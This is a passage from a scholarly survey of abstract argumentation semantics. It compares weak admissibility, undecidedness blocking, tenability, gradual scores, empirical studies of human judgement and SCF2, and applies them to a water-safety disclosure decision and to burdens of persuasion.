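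One round is not quite enough, as the museum example shows if we add an argument c that the noon tour has not left, which assumes that it is still morning. The clock's argument b attacks c, so the attacks are a→a, a→b and b→c. {b} is undisputed because only the notice remains in its reduct. {c} is also undisputed because its reduct is Graph 1, where Dung's semantics accepts nothing, so the visitor could wait for a tour that, according to the clock, has already gone. The second round excludes {c} because {b} is undisputed in the reduct of {c}. This leaves {b} as the only strongly undisputed set.

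Thimm shows that strongly undisputed sets give the expected answers in all of Baumann and colleagues' examples. They differ from weak admissibility when a self-attacker d also attacks every member of a ring a→b→c→a. For instance, d might rest on a note that calls the three witnesses, and itself, unreliable. The only weakly admissible set is the empty one. No set at all is strongly undisputed:

- {a} fails because it leaves c and d. The only remaining attacker of c is the self-attacker d, so {c} is undisputed in the reduct. {b} and {c} fail in the same way.
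- The empty set fails because {a} is undisputed in the whole framework.

If we delete d, the empty set becomes strongly undisputed again. So, as under stable semantics, a self-attacker can leave the agent without an extension, and adding unrelated arguments does not restore one. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) explains that this is because every semantics that selects conflict-free sets by testing their reducts in this way is a form of stable semantics in which a broader notion of refutation replaces attack.

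Blümel and Thimm (2023), in *Approximating Weakly Preferred Semantics in Abstract Argumentation through Vacuous Reduct Semantics*, show that repeating the test indefinitely leads to weakly preferred semantics. A *vacuous reduct semantics* is any rule that accepts a set only if some chosen semantics accepts no arguments in the set's reduct. Weakly preferred semantics is the only vacuous reduct semantics that selects conflict-free sets and applies itself to the reduct.

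Each round raises the complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Checking whether a set is undisputed is coNP-complete, and checking whether it is strongly undisputed is Π₂ᵖ-complete. For weakly preferred extensions, where the number of rounds has no fixed limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### Undecidedness blocking

Dondio and Longo (2021), in *Weakly Complete Semantics Based on Undecidedness Blocking*, change a single condition in Dung's complete labellings. Dung requires all attackers of an accepted argument to be out. Dondio and Longo require only that none of them is in:

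- an argument that is in has no attacker that is in;
- an argument that is out has at least one attacker that is in;
- an argument that is undecided has at least one undecided attacker and none that is in.

They call the result a weakly complete labelling. The name *blocking labelling* avoids confusion with Baumann and colleagues' weakly complete extensions, which are different.

Graph 1 has two blocking labellings. Argument a is undecided in both, while b is undecided in one and accepted in the other. A three-argument cycle on its own has only one blocking labelling, in which every argument is undecided, because accepting any argument would still force the agent to accept that argument's attacker.

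Blocking labellings can differ from weak admissibility when an argument's attackers attack each other. Suppose two witnesses say they saw the accused break into a shop. One says that he came alone by car and the other that he came on foot with a friend, so their arguments m and n attack each other. Both also attack i, the argument that he is innocent because the law presumes it. No weakly admissible set contains i, because {m} and {n} are each weakly admissible in the reduct by {i}. Under preferred semantics, i is out in both extensions. In one blocking labelling, however, m and n are undecided and i is in.

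Dondio and Longo took the idea from *defeasible logic*, a system of rules that hold by default. Suppose we expect a match to go ahead unless it rains, and Smith reports rain while Jones reports dry weather. An *ambiguity-blocking* version of the logic uses neither report, which leaves no reason to think the match is off, so it concludes that the match will go ahead. An *ambiguity-propagating* version draws no conclusion about the match. Dung's grounded semantics behaves like the second version. Undecidedness is broader than ambiguity because it also covers paradoxical rings, which cannot arise in defeasible logic.

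Their earlier paper, *Beyond reasonable doubt* (2019), compares the mechanism to the criminal standard of proof and to giving someone the benefit of the doubt. The comparison is persuasive in the burglary case. Caminada has pointed out that rejecting i in both extensions makes sense only if we know that one of the two witnesses is right, and a court may not know this.

But the comparison gives the wrong result in another case with the same graph. Let g be the argument that the accused is guilty because his fingerprints are on the till. Two friends give him alibis, one placing him at a cinema and the other at home. The alibis attack each other and both attack g. Under the labelling that earlier allowed the court to presume innocence, it can now convict, although the conflicting alibis may leave a reasonable doubt. Undecidedness blocking favours whichever argument is under attack, rather than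 a particular party as a burden of proof does. The court would have to add the burden of proof to the graph or choose between the labellings on other grounds.

Blocking labellings only offer i as an option. For a cautious agent, Dondio and Longo define *ub-grounded* semantics, a version that always gives exactly one labelling. The agent works through the strongly connected components in order, ignores undecided attackers from earlier components, and applies grounded semantics inside each one. It accepts s in Graph 2, accepts d and rejects e in Graph 4, and leaves p and q undecided in Graph 3. These results stay the same with four witnesses, because grounded semantics leaves both rings undecided. The agent therefore reaches the same verdicts as weak admissibility on Graphs 2 and 4, but doesn't reverse them when Ann joins the circle.

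The drawback is that tied arguments can no longer block other arguments, as they could in Pollock's account. For example, an agent that cannot choose between Smith and Jones still accepts a third claim, even though Smith's report counts against it.

Dauphin and colleagues' *semi-qualified* semantics takes this into account by ignoring an undecided attacker from an earlier component only if no labelling accepts that attacker. It therefore ignores a self-attacker or a member of a bare ring of three, but not Smith's report. To distinguish these cases, the method passes on each attacker's label and whether some other labelling accepts it. Inside a component, however, it applies Dung's semantics unchanged, so if c in the cycle a→b→c→a is the liar's self-attacking argument, the agent still accepts nothing.

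Blocking has its own problem inside a component, which *Non-Admissibility in Abstract Argumentation* (Dvořák, Rienstra and colleagues, 2022) tries to solve. In the example of the clock and the tour, the agent could block undecidedness at c instead of b, and accept c. Working through the components in order prevents this, because the agent accepts b before it reaches c. But if we add an argument d with attacks c→d and d→a, all four arguments form one component and {c} becomes possible again. The paper's *loop semantics* adds the condition that an undecided argument must also attack an undecided argument. If c is accepted, b is undecided but attacks only c, so the condition rules out {c}.

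Some problems become much easier when accepted arguments don't have to be defended. To check whether some blocking labelling accepts an argument, the agent adds it to the grounded extension. The agent then rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, accepts every argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeats. Such a labelling exists unless this leads to a contradiction. The procedure takes polynomial time, whereas the same question is NP-complete under preferred semantics, where the agent has to search for defenders. The question also becomes NP-complete for blocking labellings if the agent must follow the order of the components.

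### Tenability

All these rules require a single position that answers every attacker that counts. In a debate, however, a speaker may be able to answer each critic without having one answer for all of them. Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl study this possibility in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*.

In their example, Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of a crime (a). Colonel Mustard says he saw her leaving by the west exit (b₁), and Mr Green says he saw her leaving by the east exit (b₂). Mrs White testifies that Mustard and Professor Plum were with her in the lounge all evening (c₁). Plum testifies that Green and Mrs White were with him in the study (c₂). So b₁ and b₂ attack each other, and both attack a. The arguments c₁ and c₂ also attack each other, and c₁ attacks b₁ while c₂ attacks b₂.

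No admissible set contains a. Scarlett would need Mrs White against Mustard and Plum against Green, but Mrs White and Plum contradict each other. Weak admissibility does not help, because {b₁, c₂} and {b₂, c₁} are both admissible, so her accusers count as serious. Yet nobody can consistently press both accusations. Scarlett can cite Mrs White if the prosecutor relies on Mustard, or Plum if he relies on Green.

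*Tenability* turns this into a game. The proponent starts with the set she wants to defend, and the players take turns adding finitely many arguments to their own positions. Each position must remain conflict-free and withstand the other player's latest position, in the sense defined for cogency. The opponent's position must also beat the proponent's. A player who cannot move loses, and the proponent wins if the game never ends. A set is *tenable* if the proponent has a winning strategy.

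Suppose the prosecutor opens with {b₁} and Scarlett replies with {a, c₁}. Green's evidence would be a new attack on a, but it contradicts Mustard's evidence. Plum's evidence attacks c₁, but c₁ attacks it back. The prosecutor has no move left, and the game goes the same way if he opens with Green's evidence. So Scarlett's claim is tenable.

By contrast, i is not tenable in the burglary case. If the opponent relies on m, only n could counter it, and n also attacks i. Tenability therefore differs from undecidedness blocking, which lets an agent disregard both witnesses.

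Tenability and weak admissibility give opposite results on Graph 4. An agent that follows weakly preferred semantics accepts d, that the thermometer is broken, and rejects e. But d is not tenable, because the opponent can cite witness a, who calls the maintenance log a forgery. Only c attacks a, and c also calls the log a forgery, so the proponent cannot use c without giving up the log. For the same reason, e is tenable. When the opponent relies on d, the proponent cites a, and the opponent cannot answer with c. Together with Scarlett's case, this shows that neither weak admissibility nor tenability implies the other.

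The table shows whether an argument belongs to some weakly preferred extension, to some cogent set, to the ub-grounded extension, or to some tenable set.

| Argument | Weakly preferred | Cogent | Ub-grounded | Tenable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b in Graph 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| s in Graph 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| d in Graph 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| e in Graph 4 | no | no | no | yes |
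| i in the burglary case | no | no | yes | no |
| a in Miss Scarlett's case | no | no | yes | yes |

The outcome also depends on how much the opponent has to defend. In the *strong* version of the game, he needs only a new, unanswered attack and may leave his earlier claims undefended. Suppose Mrs Peacock says that she heard Scarlett at the scene, while Mrs White and Plum each say that Mrs Peacock was with them. The prosecutor, as opponent, opens with Mrs Peacock's testimony. If Scarlett cites Mrs White, he adds Green, whom only Plum could answer. If she cites Plum, he adds Mustard. Scarlett loses the strong game in both cases.

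She wins the ordinary game because the prosecutor must first defend Mrs Peacock against Mrs White, and the only person who contradicts Mrs White is Plum, who also contradicts Mrs Peacock. The ordinary game suits debates in which both sides must defend what they say, while the strong game suits debates in which a critic may raise doubts without defending them.

A third version, *static tenability*, covers only the first exchange. It requires that, for every finite conflict-free set, the proponent can extend her position to one that withstands that set. Deciding this is Π₂ᵖ-complete in finite frameworks. Like weak admissibility, ordinary and strong tenability are PSPACE-complete, because the players may alternate many times.

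The games also have definite outcomes in infinite frameworks, because one of the players always has a winning strategy. In Yablo's list, where weak admissibility may be undefined, no sentence is tenable. The opponent cites the next sentence, and every sentence the proponent could cite in reply also attacks the one being defended.

Scarlett's denial and Mustard's accusation are both tenable although they conflict, so tenability does not determine what an agent should believe. Any part of a tenable set is also tenable, because a speaker who has committed herself to less can still add the rest when she needs it. If someone asks Scarlett for a full account of the evening, she will have to choose between Mrs White and Plum, leaving one of her accusers unanswered.

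### Numerical strengths

*Gradual* semantics give each argument a score from 0 to 1 instead of a label. Under one of the best-studied, the *h-categorizer*, an argument's strength is

strength = 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths).

An unattacked argument scores 1, and an argument whose only attacker scores 1 scores ½. If a self-attacker has no other attackers, its score x satisfies x = 1/(1 + x), so x² + x = 1 and x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

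In an isolated ring of any length, every equation holds if all the members have this value. *On Restricting the Impact of Self-Attacking Arguments in Gradual Semantics*, by Beuselinck, Delobelle and Vesic, proves a uniqueness theorem which implies that there is no other solution. Odd and even rings therefore no longer differ, and there is no choice between two positions in an even ring.

In Graph 2, c and s both score 0.618, so they have the same status, as Bench-Capon wanted. In Graph 4, d scores 0.35 and e scores 0.74. Adding a fourth witness changes these scores to 0.29 and 0.78. Under weakly preferred semantics, by comparison, the fourth witness reverses the status of both arguments.

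The result for Graph 1 is less satisfactory, because a and b both score 0.618 and the clock therefore scores no higher than the notice that discredits itself. Beuselinck and colleagues trace this to a principle called *Equivalence*, under which arguments with equally strong attackers must be equally strong. In Graph 1, a is the only attacker of both itself and b. A rival principle, *Self-Contradiction*, requires every self-attacker to be weaker than every argument that does not attack itself. Graph 1 shows that no gradual semantics can satisfy both principles.

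Beuselinck and colleagues choose Self-Contradiction. Their semantics, *nsa* (for "no self-attacks"), gives every self-attacker 0 and scores all other arguments with the h-categorizer formula. Those arguments get the scores they would have without the self-attackers, so the clock in Graph 1 scores 1. The zero is stipulated, because the formula would give 1 to an argument whose only attacker scores 0. Like cogency, nsa discounts only self-attackers, so s stays at 0.618 in Graph 2, whereas weakly preferred semantics accepts it.

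An earlier semantics by Matt and Toni also gives self-attackers a score of 0, but still lets them lower their targets' scores. It scores an argument by a game in which the proponent picks a set containing the argument and the opponent picks any set. The proponent gets 0 if her set contains a conflict and 1 if the opponent's set does not attack hers. Otherwise her payoff depends on the number of attacks in each direction. Unlike in a tenability game, the opponent may pick a set that contains a conflict. In Graph 1 he can play the notice, which lowers the clock's score to 0.25. A notice that nothing attacked, including itself, would lower the score by the same amount.

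Matt and Toni's semantics is also slow to compute. Beuselinck and colleagues tested it on 2,160 random graphs with 5 to 500 arguments, and it consistently reached the 15-minute time limit on graphs with more than 15 arguments. Nsa took less than a second to compute on average, even for large graphs.

An agent that uses scores still has to decide which arguments to act on. If it accepts every argument above a threshold, then in Graph 2 it accepts either all of s, a, b and c or none of them, because all four score 0.618. If it accepts all four, it believes John about his birthplace but also accepts three arguments that attack one another. To accept s alone, it needs a rule that uses the attacks as well as the scores.

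## How people judge arguments attacked by a cycle

Supporters of each semantics described so far have defended it by appealing to what seems reasonable in an example. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) proposed collecting data on how people judge such cases. In their studies, people lost confidence in an argument when a second argument attacked it, and regained confidence when a third argument attacked the second. They also regained confidence when the second argument was attacked by two arguments that attacked each other, where grounded semantics leaves everything undecided. None of the graphs in these studies contained an odd cycle.

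Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume later ran two experiments that did include odd cycles. Participants read arguments in ordinary language and marked each one "accept", "reject" or "undecided". They answered alone, discussed the arguments in a small group, then answered alone again. The researchers added the discussion because people do poorly on logic puzzles when working alone and better in groups.

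A semantics may allow several extensions, but each participant gave only one answer per argument. Cramer and Guillaume therefore counted a semantics as predicting "accept" if every extension contains the argument, "reject" if every extension attacks it, and "undecided" otherwise.

### Three sources that discredit one another

*Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) describes the first experiment, which involved 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. Twenty-five of them, in five groups of five, judged a story with the attacks of Graph 4. In the story, an encyclopedia describes an institute as unserious, the institute says the same of a research centre, and the centre calls the encyclopedia unreliable. Argument d uses one premise from each of these sources to conclude that a specimen contains an enzyme. Argument e relies on an older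 encyclopedia to conclude that the specimen contains no enzymes. An agent following cf2 rejects d and accepts e, while one following grounded or preferred semantics leaves both undecided.

The students gave 50 final answers about d and e. Of these, 28 matched cf2, 6 were "undecided" and 16 were neither. Before the discussion, 20 answers matched cf2, 11 were "undecided" and 19 were neither, and cf2 did not predict the answers significantly better than chance. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) analyse the same data in more detail in *Reasoning on conflicting information*.

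This is weak evidence for cf2. The 50 answers came from only five discussions, and some students may have gone along with their group. Readers of the story also have a reason to reject d that does not depend on the cycle. Argument d needs all three sources to be reliable, but if any one is reliable, another is not. In the thermometer story, by contrast, the maintenance log may be genuine even if all three witnesses are unreliable.

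The 16 remaining answers accepted d or rejected e, as weak admissibility recommends. Cramer and Guillaume suggest a simpler explanation, that students distrusted e because its source is an encyclopedia from 1962, while the other sources date from 2003 or later.

It is also unclear how closely the students followed the attacks, which they had drawn themselves before judging the arguments. Across all the graphs in the experiment, cf2 predicted 72.4% of final answers when Guillaume and colleagues applied it to the intended graph, but only 63.6% when they applied it to each student's own drawing.

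The content of a story had a large effect on people's answers. Another graph replaced the ring in Graph 4 with a tie, so that preferred semantics and cf2 both predict that people will reject d and accept e. Answers matched this prediction 100% of the time for a scientific story and 97.5% for a mathematical one, but only 67.5% for an implausible news report about a lion hunt.

### Treasure on an island

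*Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) used a fictional island to reduce the influence of background knowledge. The islanders say where treasure is buried and which other islanders are untrustworthy. Sixty-one undergraduates took part, mostly in groups of three. The experiment used 12 graphs with 60 arguments in total, and each participant saw six of the graphs, both as text and as drawings. Participants were told to trust an islander unless there was a good reason not to.

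The table shows how often each semantics predicted the final answers. The last column shows how many of the 60 arguments each semantics leaves undecided.

| Semantics | All 61 participants | 49 coherent participants | 27 who departed from grounded | Arguments left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% | 48 |
| cf2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% | 42 |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 37 |
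| stage2 | 68.4% | 74.2% | 74.9% | 35 |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 68.1% | 65.8% | 32 |
| Stage | 62.8% | 67.1% | 67.0% | 30 |

Twelve participants often gave incoherent answers, such as accepting both an argument and its attacker. Excluding them leaves 49, of whom 22 never gave a coherent answer that differed from grounded semantics. These 22 seem to have ticked "undecided" whenever there was any reason for doubt. The other 27 did so less consistently.

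Someone who ticked "undecided" for every argument would agree with grounded semantics 80% of the time, with cf2 70% and with stage semantics 50%. The ranking in the first two columns of percentages is close to this order, so those figures may largely reflect how often people chose "undecided". The 27 participants' answers are more informative, and cf2 predicted them significantly better than any of the other five semantics. But grounded semantics was bound to do worse in this group, because Cramer and Guillaume selected these participants for giving answers that departed from it.

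### The graphs with odd cycles

Five of the 12 graphs contain an odd cycle. About 30 people judged each graph, including roughly half of the 27, so the percentages for single graphs are imprecise.

Graph 4 appears again among the five. Lisa, Mila and Neil denounce one another in a ring, all three denounce Olivia, and Olivia denounces Peter. In *Comparing the cognitive plausibility of abstract argumentation semantics based on empirical studies* (Cramer, 2020), 44% of participants accepted Peter's argument, as cf2 predicts, and slightly more than half were undecided, as preferred semantics predicts. Two-thirds of those from the group of 27 accepted it.

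This is a fairer test than the enzyme story because Olivia's argument does not rely on her three critics. Under weak admissibility, her argument should be accepted and Peter's rejected, but almost nobody rejected Peter's. Weak admissibility therefore describes people's reasoning poorly here. But the people who accepted Peter's argument need not have reasoned in the way cf2 describes, since they may simply have counted three critics against Olivia.

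Another graph matches a case Gabbay raised against cf2, in which Mary denounces both of the other witnesses, including the only one who denounces her. On the island, Ron denounces Sarah, Sarah denounces Tom, and Tom denounces Ron, Sarah and Ursula. Ursula denounces Vincent. Preferred and stage2 semantics accept Tom's argument and therefore Vincent's. No participant accepted Vincent's argument; 72% were undecided about it and 28% rejected it. Gabbay thought cf2 was wrong to ignore the extra attack, but these participants gave it no more weight than cf2 does.

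In the longer version of Graph 5, Ron and Sarah denounce each other, and Sarah denounces one member of a ring of three. Semi-stable and stage semantics accept Sarah's argument because that decides the status of every argument in the ring. Most of the 27 people who saw this graph left the tie between Ron and Sarah undecided, as cf2 does. However, the instructions had used a tie between two islanders as an example of when to tick "undecided".

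The other two graphs with odd cycles belong to a series that tests whether the number of witnesses matters. In each graph, two neighbouring arguments in a cycle attack an argument g, and g attacks h. Only the length of the cycle varies. The table gives the predictions for h and the most common answer among the 27 participants.

| Members of the ring | Preferred | cf2 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
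| Three | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Four | accept | accept | accept |
| Five | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Six | accept | undecided | accept |

In a ring of four or six, each of the two stable positions includes one of the two neighbours that attack g, so g is out and h is in. In a ring of three or five, cf2 allows a choice that avoids both neighbours. Baroni and Giacomin designed cf2 to treat odd and even cycles alike, but here its result for h differs between rings of three and four.

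The most common answers follow the odd-even pattern, which fits Bench-Capon's view that parity matters, but the evidence for the last row is thin. For the six-member cycle, 60% of the people in the group of 27 accepted h and 33% were undecided. Among everyone who saw the graph, 38% accepted h and 45% were undecided.

### SCF2

Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, combined these results with two new principles to design a variant of cf2:

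- *Irrelevance of necessarily rejected arguments:* if every extension attacks an argument, deleting that argument does not change the extensions.
- *Strong completeness outside odd cycles:* if neither an argument nor any of its attackers lies on an odd cycle, every extension contains the argument or one of its attackers.

The reason for the first principle is that no rational party to a debate would put forward an argument that every extension attacks. Preferred semantics violates the principle in Mary's case. The only preferred extension accepts Mary's argument and rejects John's, but deleting John's argument leaves Mary and Robin tied. A defender of preferred semantics can reply that John's argument matters because it makes believing Robin incoherent. Anyone who believes Robin must reject Mary's argument, which leaves John's attack on Robin unanswered. The principle therefore assumes that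 this reply is wrong.

The second principle rules out the extra sets that cf2 allows in the ring of six, such as {a, d}, which contains neither c nor c's only attacker, b.

To find an SCF2 extension, an agent first deletes every argument that attacks itself. It then works through the components in order, as under cf2, but in each one it considers only the conflict-free sets that satisfy the second principle, and accepts one that is not contained in a larger such set.

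In Graph 1, the first step deletes a, so the only extension is {b}. In Graph 5, the first step deletes c, the liar's argument. Arguments a and b then form a component without odd cycles, and the agent must accept one of them, so the extensions are {a} and {b}. Adding an attack from c on b would not change these extensions, but under stage2 semantics it would force the agent to accept b.

SCF2 gives the same extensions as cf2 on all five test graphs. They differ in the recorder example where the liar's argument completes a three-argument attack cycle. In that example, the agent must accept that the recorder was unplugged under SCF2 but not under cf2.

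Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, prove that every finite framework has an SCF2 extension, that all SCF2 extensions are naive sets, and that SCF2 satisfies directionality and both new principles. SCF2 adds three steps to naive semantics: deleting self-attackers, working through components in order, and applying the condition on odd cycles. Leaving out any of them makes at least one of the three principles fail. But SCF2 still accepts members of odd rings, so it cannot satisfy reinstatement. It also still allows an agent in Graph 2 to believe John about his birthplace but not about Robin.

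In the treasure experiment, SCF2 predicted 75.4% of all answers and 80.7% of those from the group of 27, compared with 75.5% and 79.8% for cf2. The differences are not significant. Cramer and van der Torre proposed SCF2 after the experiment, and among the 12 graphs it differs from cf2 only on the ring of six, where cf2 had failed. The same answers are therefore not an independent test of SCF2, and in 2019 they called the findings preliminary. Neither experiment included a self-attacking argument, so the decision to delete such arguments has no experimental support.

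### Can untrained judgement settle the dispute?

The two experiments gave different results for grounded semantics. In the first, it was clearly the worst of the three semantics, predicting 49.2% of final answers. In the second, it tied for best. Cramer and Guillaume think the treasure stories were harder, so more people fell back on "undecided". When a tie replaced the ring in Graph 4, 83% accepted e in the first experiment but 55% in the second. The 2022 paper reanalyses the first experiment, so it is not a replication. In their 2023 review of work comparing abstract semantics with human judgement, Cramer and van der Torre list only these two experiments and those of Rahwan and colleagues.

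*Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation* (2024) describes training language models on argumentation frameworks with worked explanations of which arguments are acceptable. Such training can show how well a model learns a given semantics, but not what it would conclude from a story about three witnesses.

Better data would still not show which semantics an agent ought to follow, since most people can make the same mistake, but researchers can use data to test claims about what people find intuitive. Bench-Capon traces his intuitions to legal argument, and most of these participants were probably not lawyers. We also learn little from the experiments about the options that cf2 offers, because each participant had to give a single verdict on each argument and nobody had to say which arguments could be accepted together.

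In a simple test of Graph 1, half the participants could judge the museum clock after reading the notice that discredits itself, and the other half could judge the liar's claim about his birthplace. The attacks are the same in both cases, so if people trusted the clock but not the liar, the difference would have to come from something the graph doesn't represent.

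## One decision under every semantics

The participants in these experiments only had to mark arguments on a form. Someone who has to act on the arguments also needs a rule for turning the marks into a decision, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of semantics.

Suppose a water company's laboratory has found lead in a town's supply, and the manager on duty must decide this evening whether to disclose the result. Argument s is that she should disclose it, because the laboratory found lead. Three reports on her desk make the decision harder:

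- a: the auditor is unreliable, because the accreditation agency says so.
- b: the laboratory is unreliable, because the auditor says so.
- c: the agency is unreliable, because the laboratory says so.

Each report undercuts the next, so a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a. Since s relies on the laboratory, b attacks s too. This is Graph 2 with a decision in place of John's birthplace.

Under stable semantics the manager has no position. Under grounded and preferred semantics she accepts no arguments and suspends judgement about disclosure. Under stage and cf2 semantics she has three possible positions. In {a, s} and {c, s} she discloses the result, and in {b} she believes the auditor and withholds it. Under weakly preferred semantics her only position is {s}, so she discloses the result.

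The table gives the extensions of all five test graphs, with ∅ for the empty set. The cogency row lists the largest cogent sets.

| Semantics | Graph 1 | Graph 2 | Graph 3 | Graph 4 | Graph 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks* | a→a, a→b | a→b→c→a, b→s | a→b→c→a, c→p, p↔q | a→b→c→a, all three→d, d→e | a↔b, b→c, c→c |
| Stable | none | none | none | none | {b} |
| Semi-stable | ∅ | ∅ | {q} | ∅ | {b} |
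| Grounded | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Preferred | ∅ | ∅ | {q} | ∅ | {a}, {b} |
| Stage | {b} | {b}, {a, s}, {c, s} | {a, p}, {a, q}, {b, p}, {b, q}, {c, q} | {a, e}, {b, e}, {c, e} | {b} |
| cf2, stage2, SCF2 | {b} | {b}, {a, s}, {c, s} | {a, p}, {a, q}, {b, p}, {b, q}, {c, q} | {a, e}, {b, e}, {c, e} | {a}, {b} |
| Weakly preferred | {b} | {s} | {p}, {q} | {d} | {a}, {b} |
| Cogency | {b} | ∅ | {q} | ∅ | {a}, {b} |
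| Ub-grounded | {b} | {s} | ∅ | {d} | ∅ |

Sceptical agents reach opposite conclusions only in Graph 4, where weakly preferred semantics accepts d and cf2 rejects it. In the other graphs, some semantics accept an argument that others leave open. This difference also matters, because the manager will either disclose the result tonight or not, and suspending judgement does not tell her which to do.

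### From acceptance to action

Four simple rules could link the extensions to her decision. In the table, an extension rejects s if one of its members attacks s.

| Rule | Grounded or preferred | Stage or cf2 | Weakly preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose only if every extension contains s | withhold | withhold | disclose |
| Disclose if at least one extension contains s | withhold | disclose | disclose |
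| Disclose unless at least one extension rejects s | disclose | withhold | disclose |
| Disclose unless every extension rejects s | disclose | disclose | disclose |

Under grounded and preferred semantics, the manager withholds the result if the rule requires a reason to disclose it, and discloses it if the rule requires a reason to withhold it. Under weakly preferred semantics, all four rules lead to disclosure.

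Asking only whether some extension contains an argument can lead to conflicting decisions. Suppose the manager must also decide whether to cancel the laboratory's contract, and b is a good reason to cancel it. One cf2 extension contains s and another contains b, so she would publish the laboratory's finding and also dismiss the laboratory as unreliable. To avoid this, she has to pick one extension and base all her decisions on it.

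She also should not treat the number of extensions containing s as a measure of its support. With three reports in the ring, s belongs to two of the three cf2 extensions. With four reports it belongs to one of two, and with five reports to three of five, although the auditor's criticism of the laboratory is the same each time.

Prakken, in *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, argues that an agent should be sceptical about facts but may choose freely between actions. In his example, a lecturer wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk in a remote town that day. He cannot work in a car or on a bus and has no reason to prefer either aim, so he may pick one. Then a friend tells him about a train on which he could work. Another friend warns him of a rail strike, which the first friend doubts. If the lecturer trusts both friends equally,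 he should not plan to take the train just because believing that it will run is one coherent position.

Prakken's procedure divides arguments into factual and practical ones, and practical arguments can never defeat factual ones. The agent first computes the grounded extension of the whole framework. It then deletes every argument that a factual argument attacks, unless the grounded extension attacks that factual argument. The preferred extensions of what remains are the agent's options.

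In the manager's case, the three reports are factual and the grounded extension is empty, so the procedure deletes s because of b and deletes the reports because they attack one another. This leaves the manager with no argument for disclosing the result.

Deleting s has a stronger effect than suspending judgement on it. Let t be the argument that the press officer can go home, and suppose that only s attacks it. Under preferred semantics, t stays undecided because s does. Prakken's procedure has deleted s, so the manager accepts t and sends the press officer home. She makes her later plans as she would if the laboratory had been proved wrong, although there is only doubt about it.

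If the ring consists of practical reasons, as with the three therapies that studies rank in a circle, the procedure deletes nothing. But preferred semantics accepts none of the therapies, so the physician has nothing to choose from. Prakken picked grounded and preferred semantics partly because they were the only ones with elegant proof procedures in the form of argument games. Using cf2 or stage2 for the practical arguments would keep his distinction between belief and action and let the physician choose among the three therapies.

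Bench-Capon objected that an agent with only doubtful factual support for each of its options could not rationally do anything. One of the two responses Prakken considers is to present all the credulously acceptable arguments to a human user, who then decides, but he thinks this blurs the difference between conflicts over facts and conflicts over actions. A factual dispute has a true answer to find, so the lecturer should phone the railway company, whereas nothing corresponds to truth in a choice between two acceptable actions.

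The other option is to compare expected harm. Suppose silence about real lead would do twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, and ignore all other consequences. If p is the probability of lead, disclosure is better when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 5%). A manager who doesn't accept the laboratory's finding may still think that lead is more than 5% likely. Prakken agrees that such calculations can be sound when the numbers are available. Often they aren't, and the calculation doesn't show the reasoning used to estimate them. Here the manager would still have to decide how much the auditor's report should lower p.

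### Who bears the cost of doubt

The manager can suspend judgement about s, but the residents will drink the water tonight unless somebody warns them. If her default is to say nothing when no argument wins, she has already decided that a false alarm is worse than a missed warning, or at least that the company should act as if it were.

She could instead add the case for silence to the graph. Let w be the argument that the company should wait for a second test, because a false alarm would cause harm. Arguments s and w attack each other, and b still attacks s. This turns Graph 2 into Graph 3, with s as p and w as q. Under preferred semantics, the manager had no opinion before, but now she accepts w and waits. Under weakly preferred semantics, she had to disclose before, but now she may disclose or wait. The evidence about the lead and the laboratory is the same. The manager has only written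 down an alternative she already had, and no semantics determines whether she should include it.

Courts face the same problem and solve it with a *burden of persuasion*, which makes the party that bears it lose the point if doubt remains. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, model this in two stages. They first label the arguments without regard to the burden, then use the burden to revise the labels of undecided arguments. This can give a court a single outcome in a dispute that would otherwise stay open.

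*The Burden of Persuasion in Abstract Argumentation* (Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor, 2021) discusses a legal case with the same attacks as Graph 2. A patient says that his doctor is liable for an unsuccessful and harmful therapy. The doctor's expert replies that she was diligent, because a leading journal reports that the therapy usually succeeds. The patient's expert answers that a therapy with a higher success rate was available. The court's expert objects that the evidence for the better therapy comes from too small a part of the literature. But the argument for the doctor's diligence relies on one good journal being enough, so it attacks this objection and completes the ring.

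In some legal systems, the doctor has the burden of showing that she was diligent. Under cf2, two extensions contain the patient's claim and one contains the doctor's defence. Because the defence has not removed the doubt, the burden rules out the extension containing the defence, and the court finds the doctor liable. Under weak admissibility, the court reaches the same result without the burden. Under Dung's semantics, the court can accept nothing, wherever the burden lies, and Kampik and his co-authors say that legal reasoning needs a more credulous approach.

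Their method first evaluates only the arguments that carry no burden. In the doctor's case, this is the patient's claim, which is acceptable on its own. The method then evaluates the whole graph and discards an extension if another one preserves more of the earlier conclusions.

If the manager has to justify silence, the reports carry a burden and s does not. Under cf2, the method then keeps {a, s} and {c, s} and discards {b}, so she discloses the result. If s carries the burden instead, the method evaluates the three reports first. It then keeps all three extensions, because each contains a different report. For such cases, Kampik and colleagues suggest checking whether the burdened argument belongs to every extension. Since s does not, the manager withholds the result. Her decision therefore depends on who has to persuade whom, even when the reports and the semantics stay the same.

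Under weakly preferred semantics, she discloses the result in both cases because {s} is the only extension. Argument s then satisfies its burden even though nobody has answered the auditor. This is strange for a rule that is supposed to require an argument to overcome all relevant objections.

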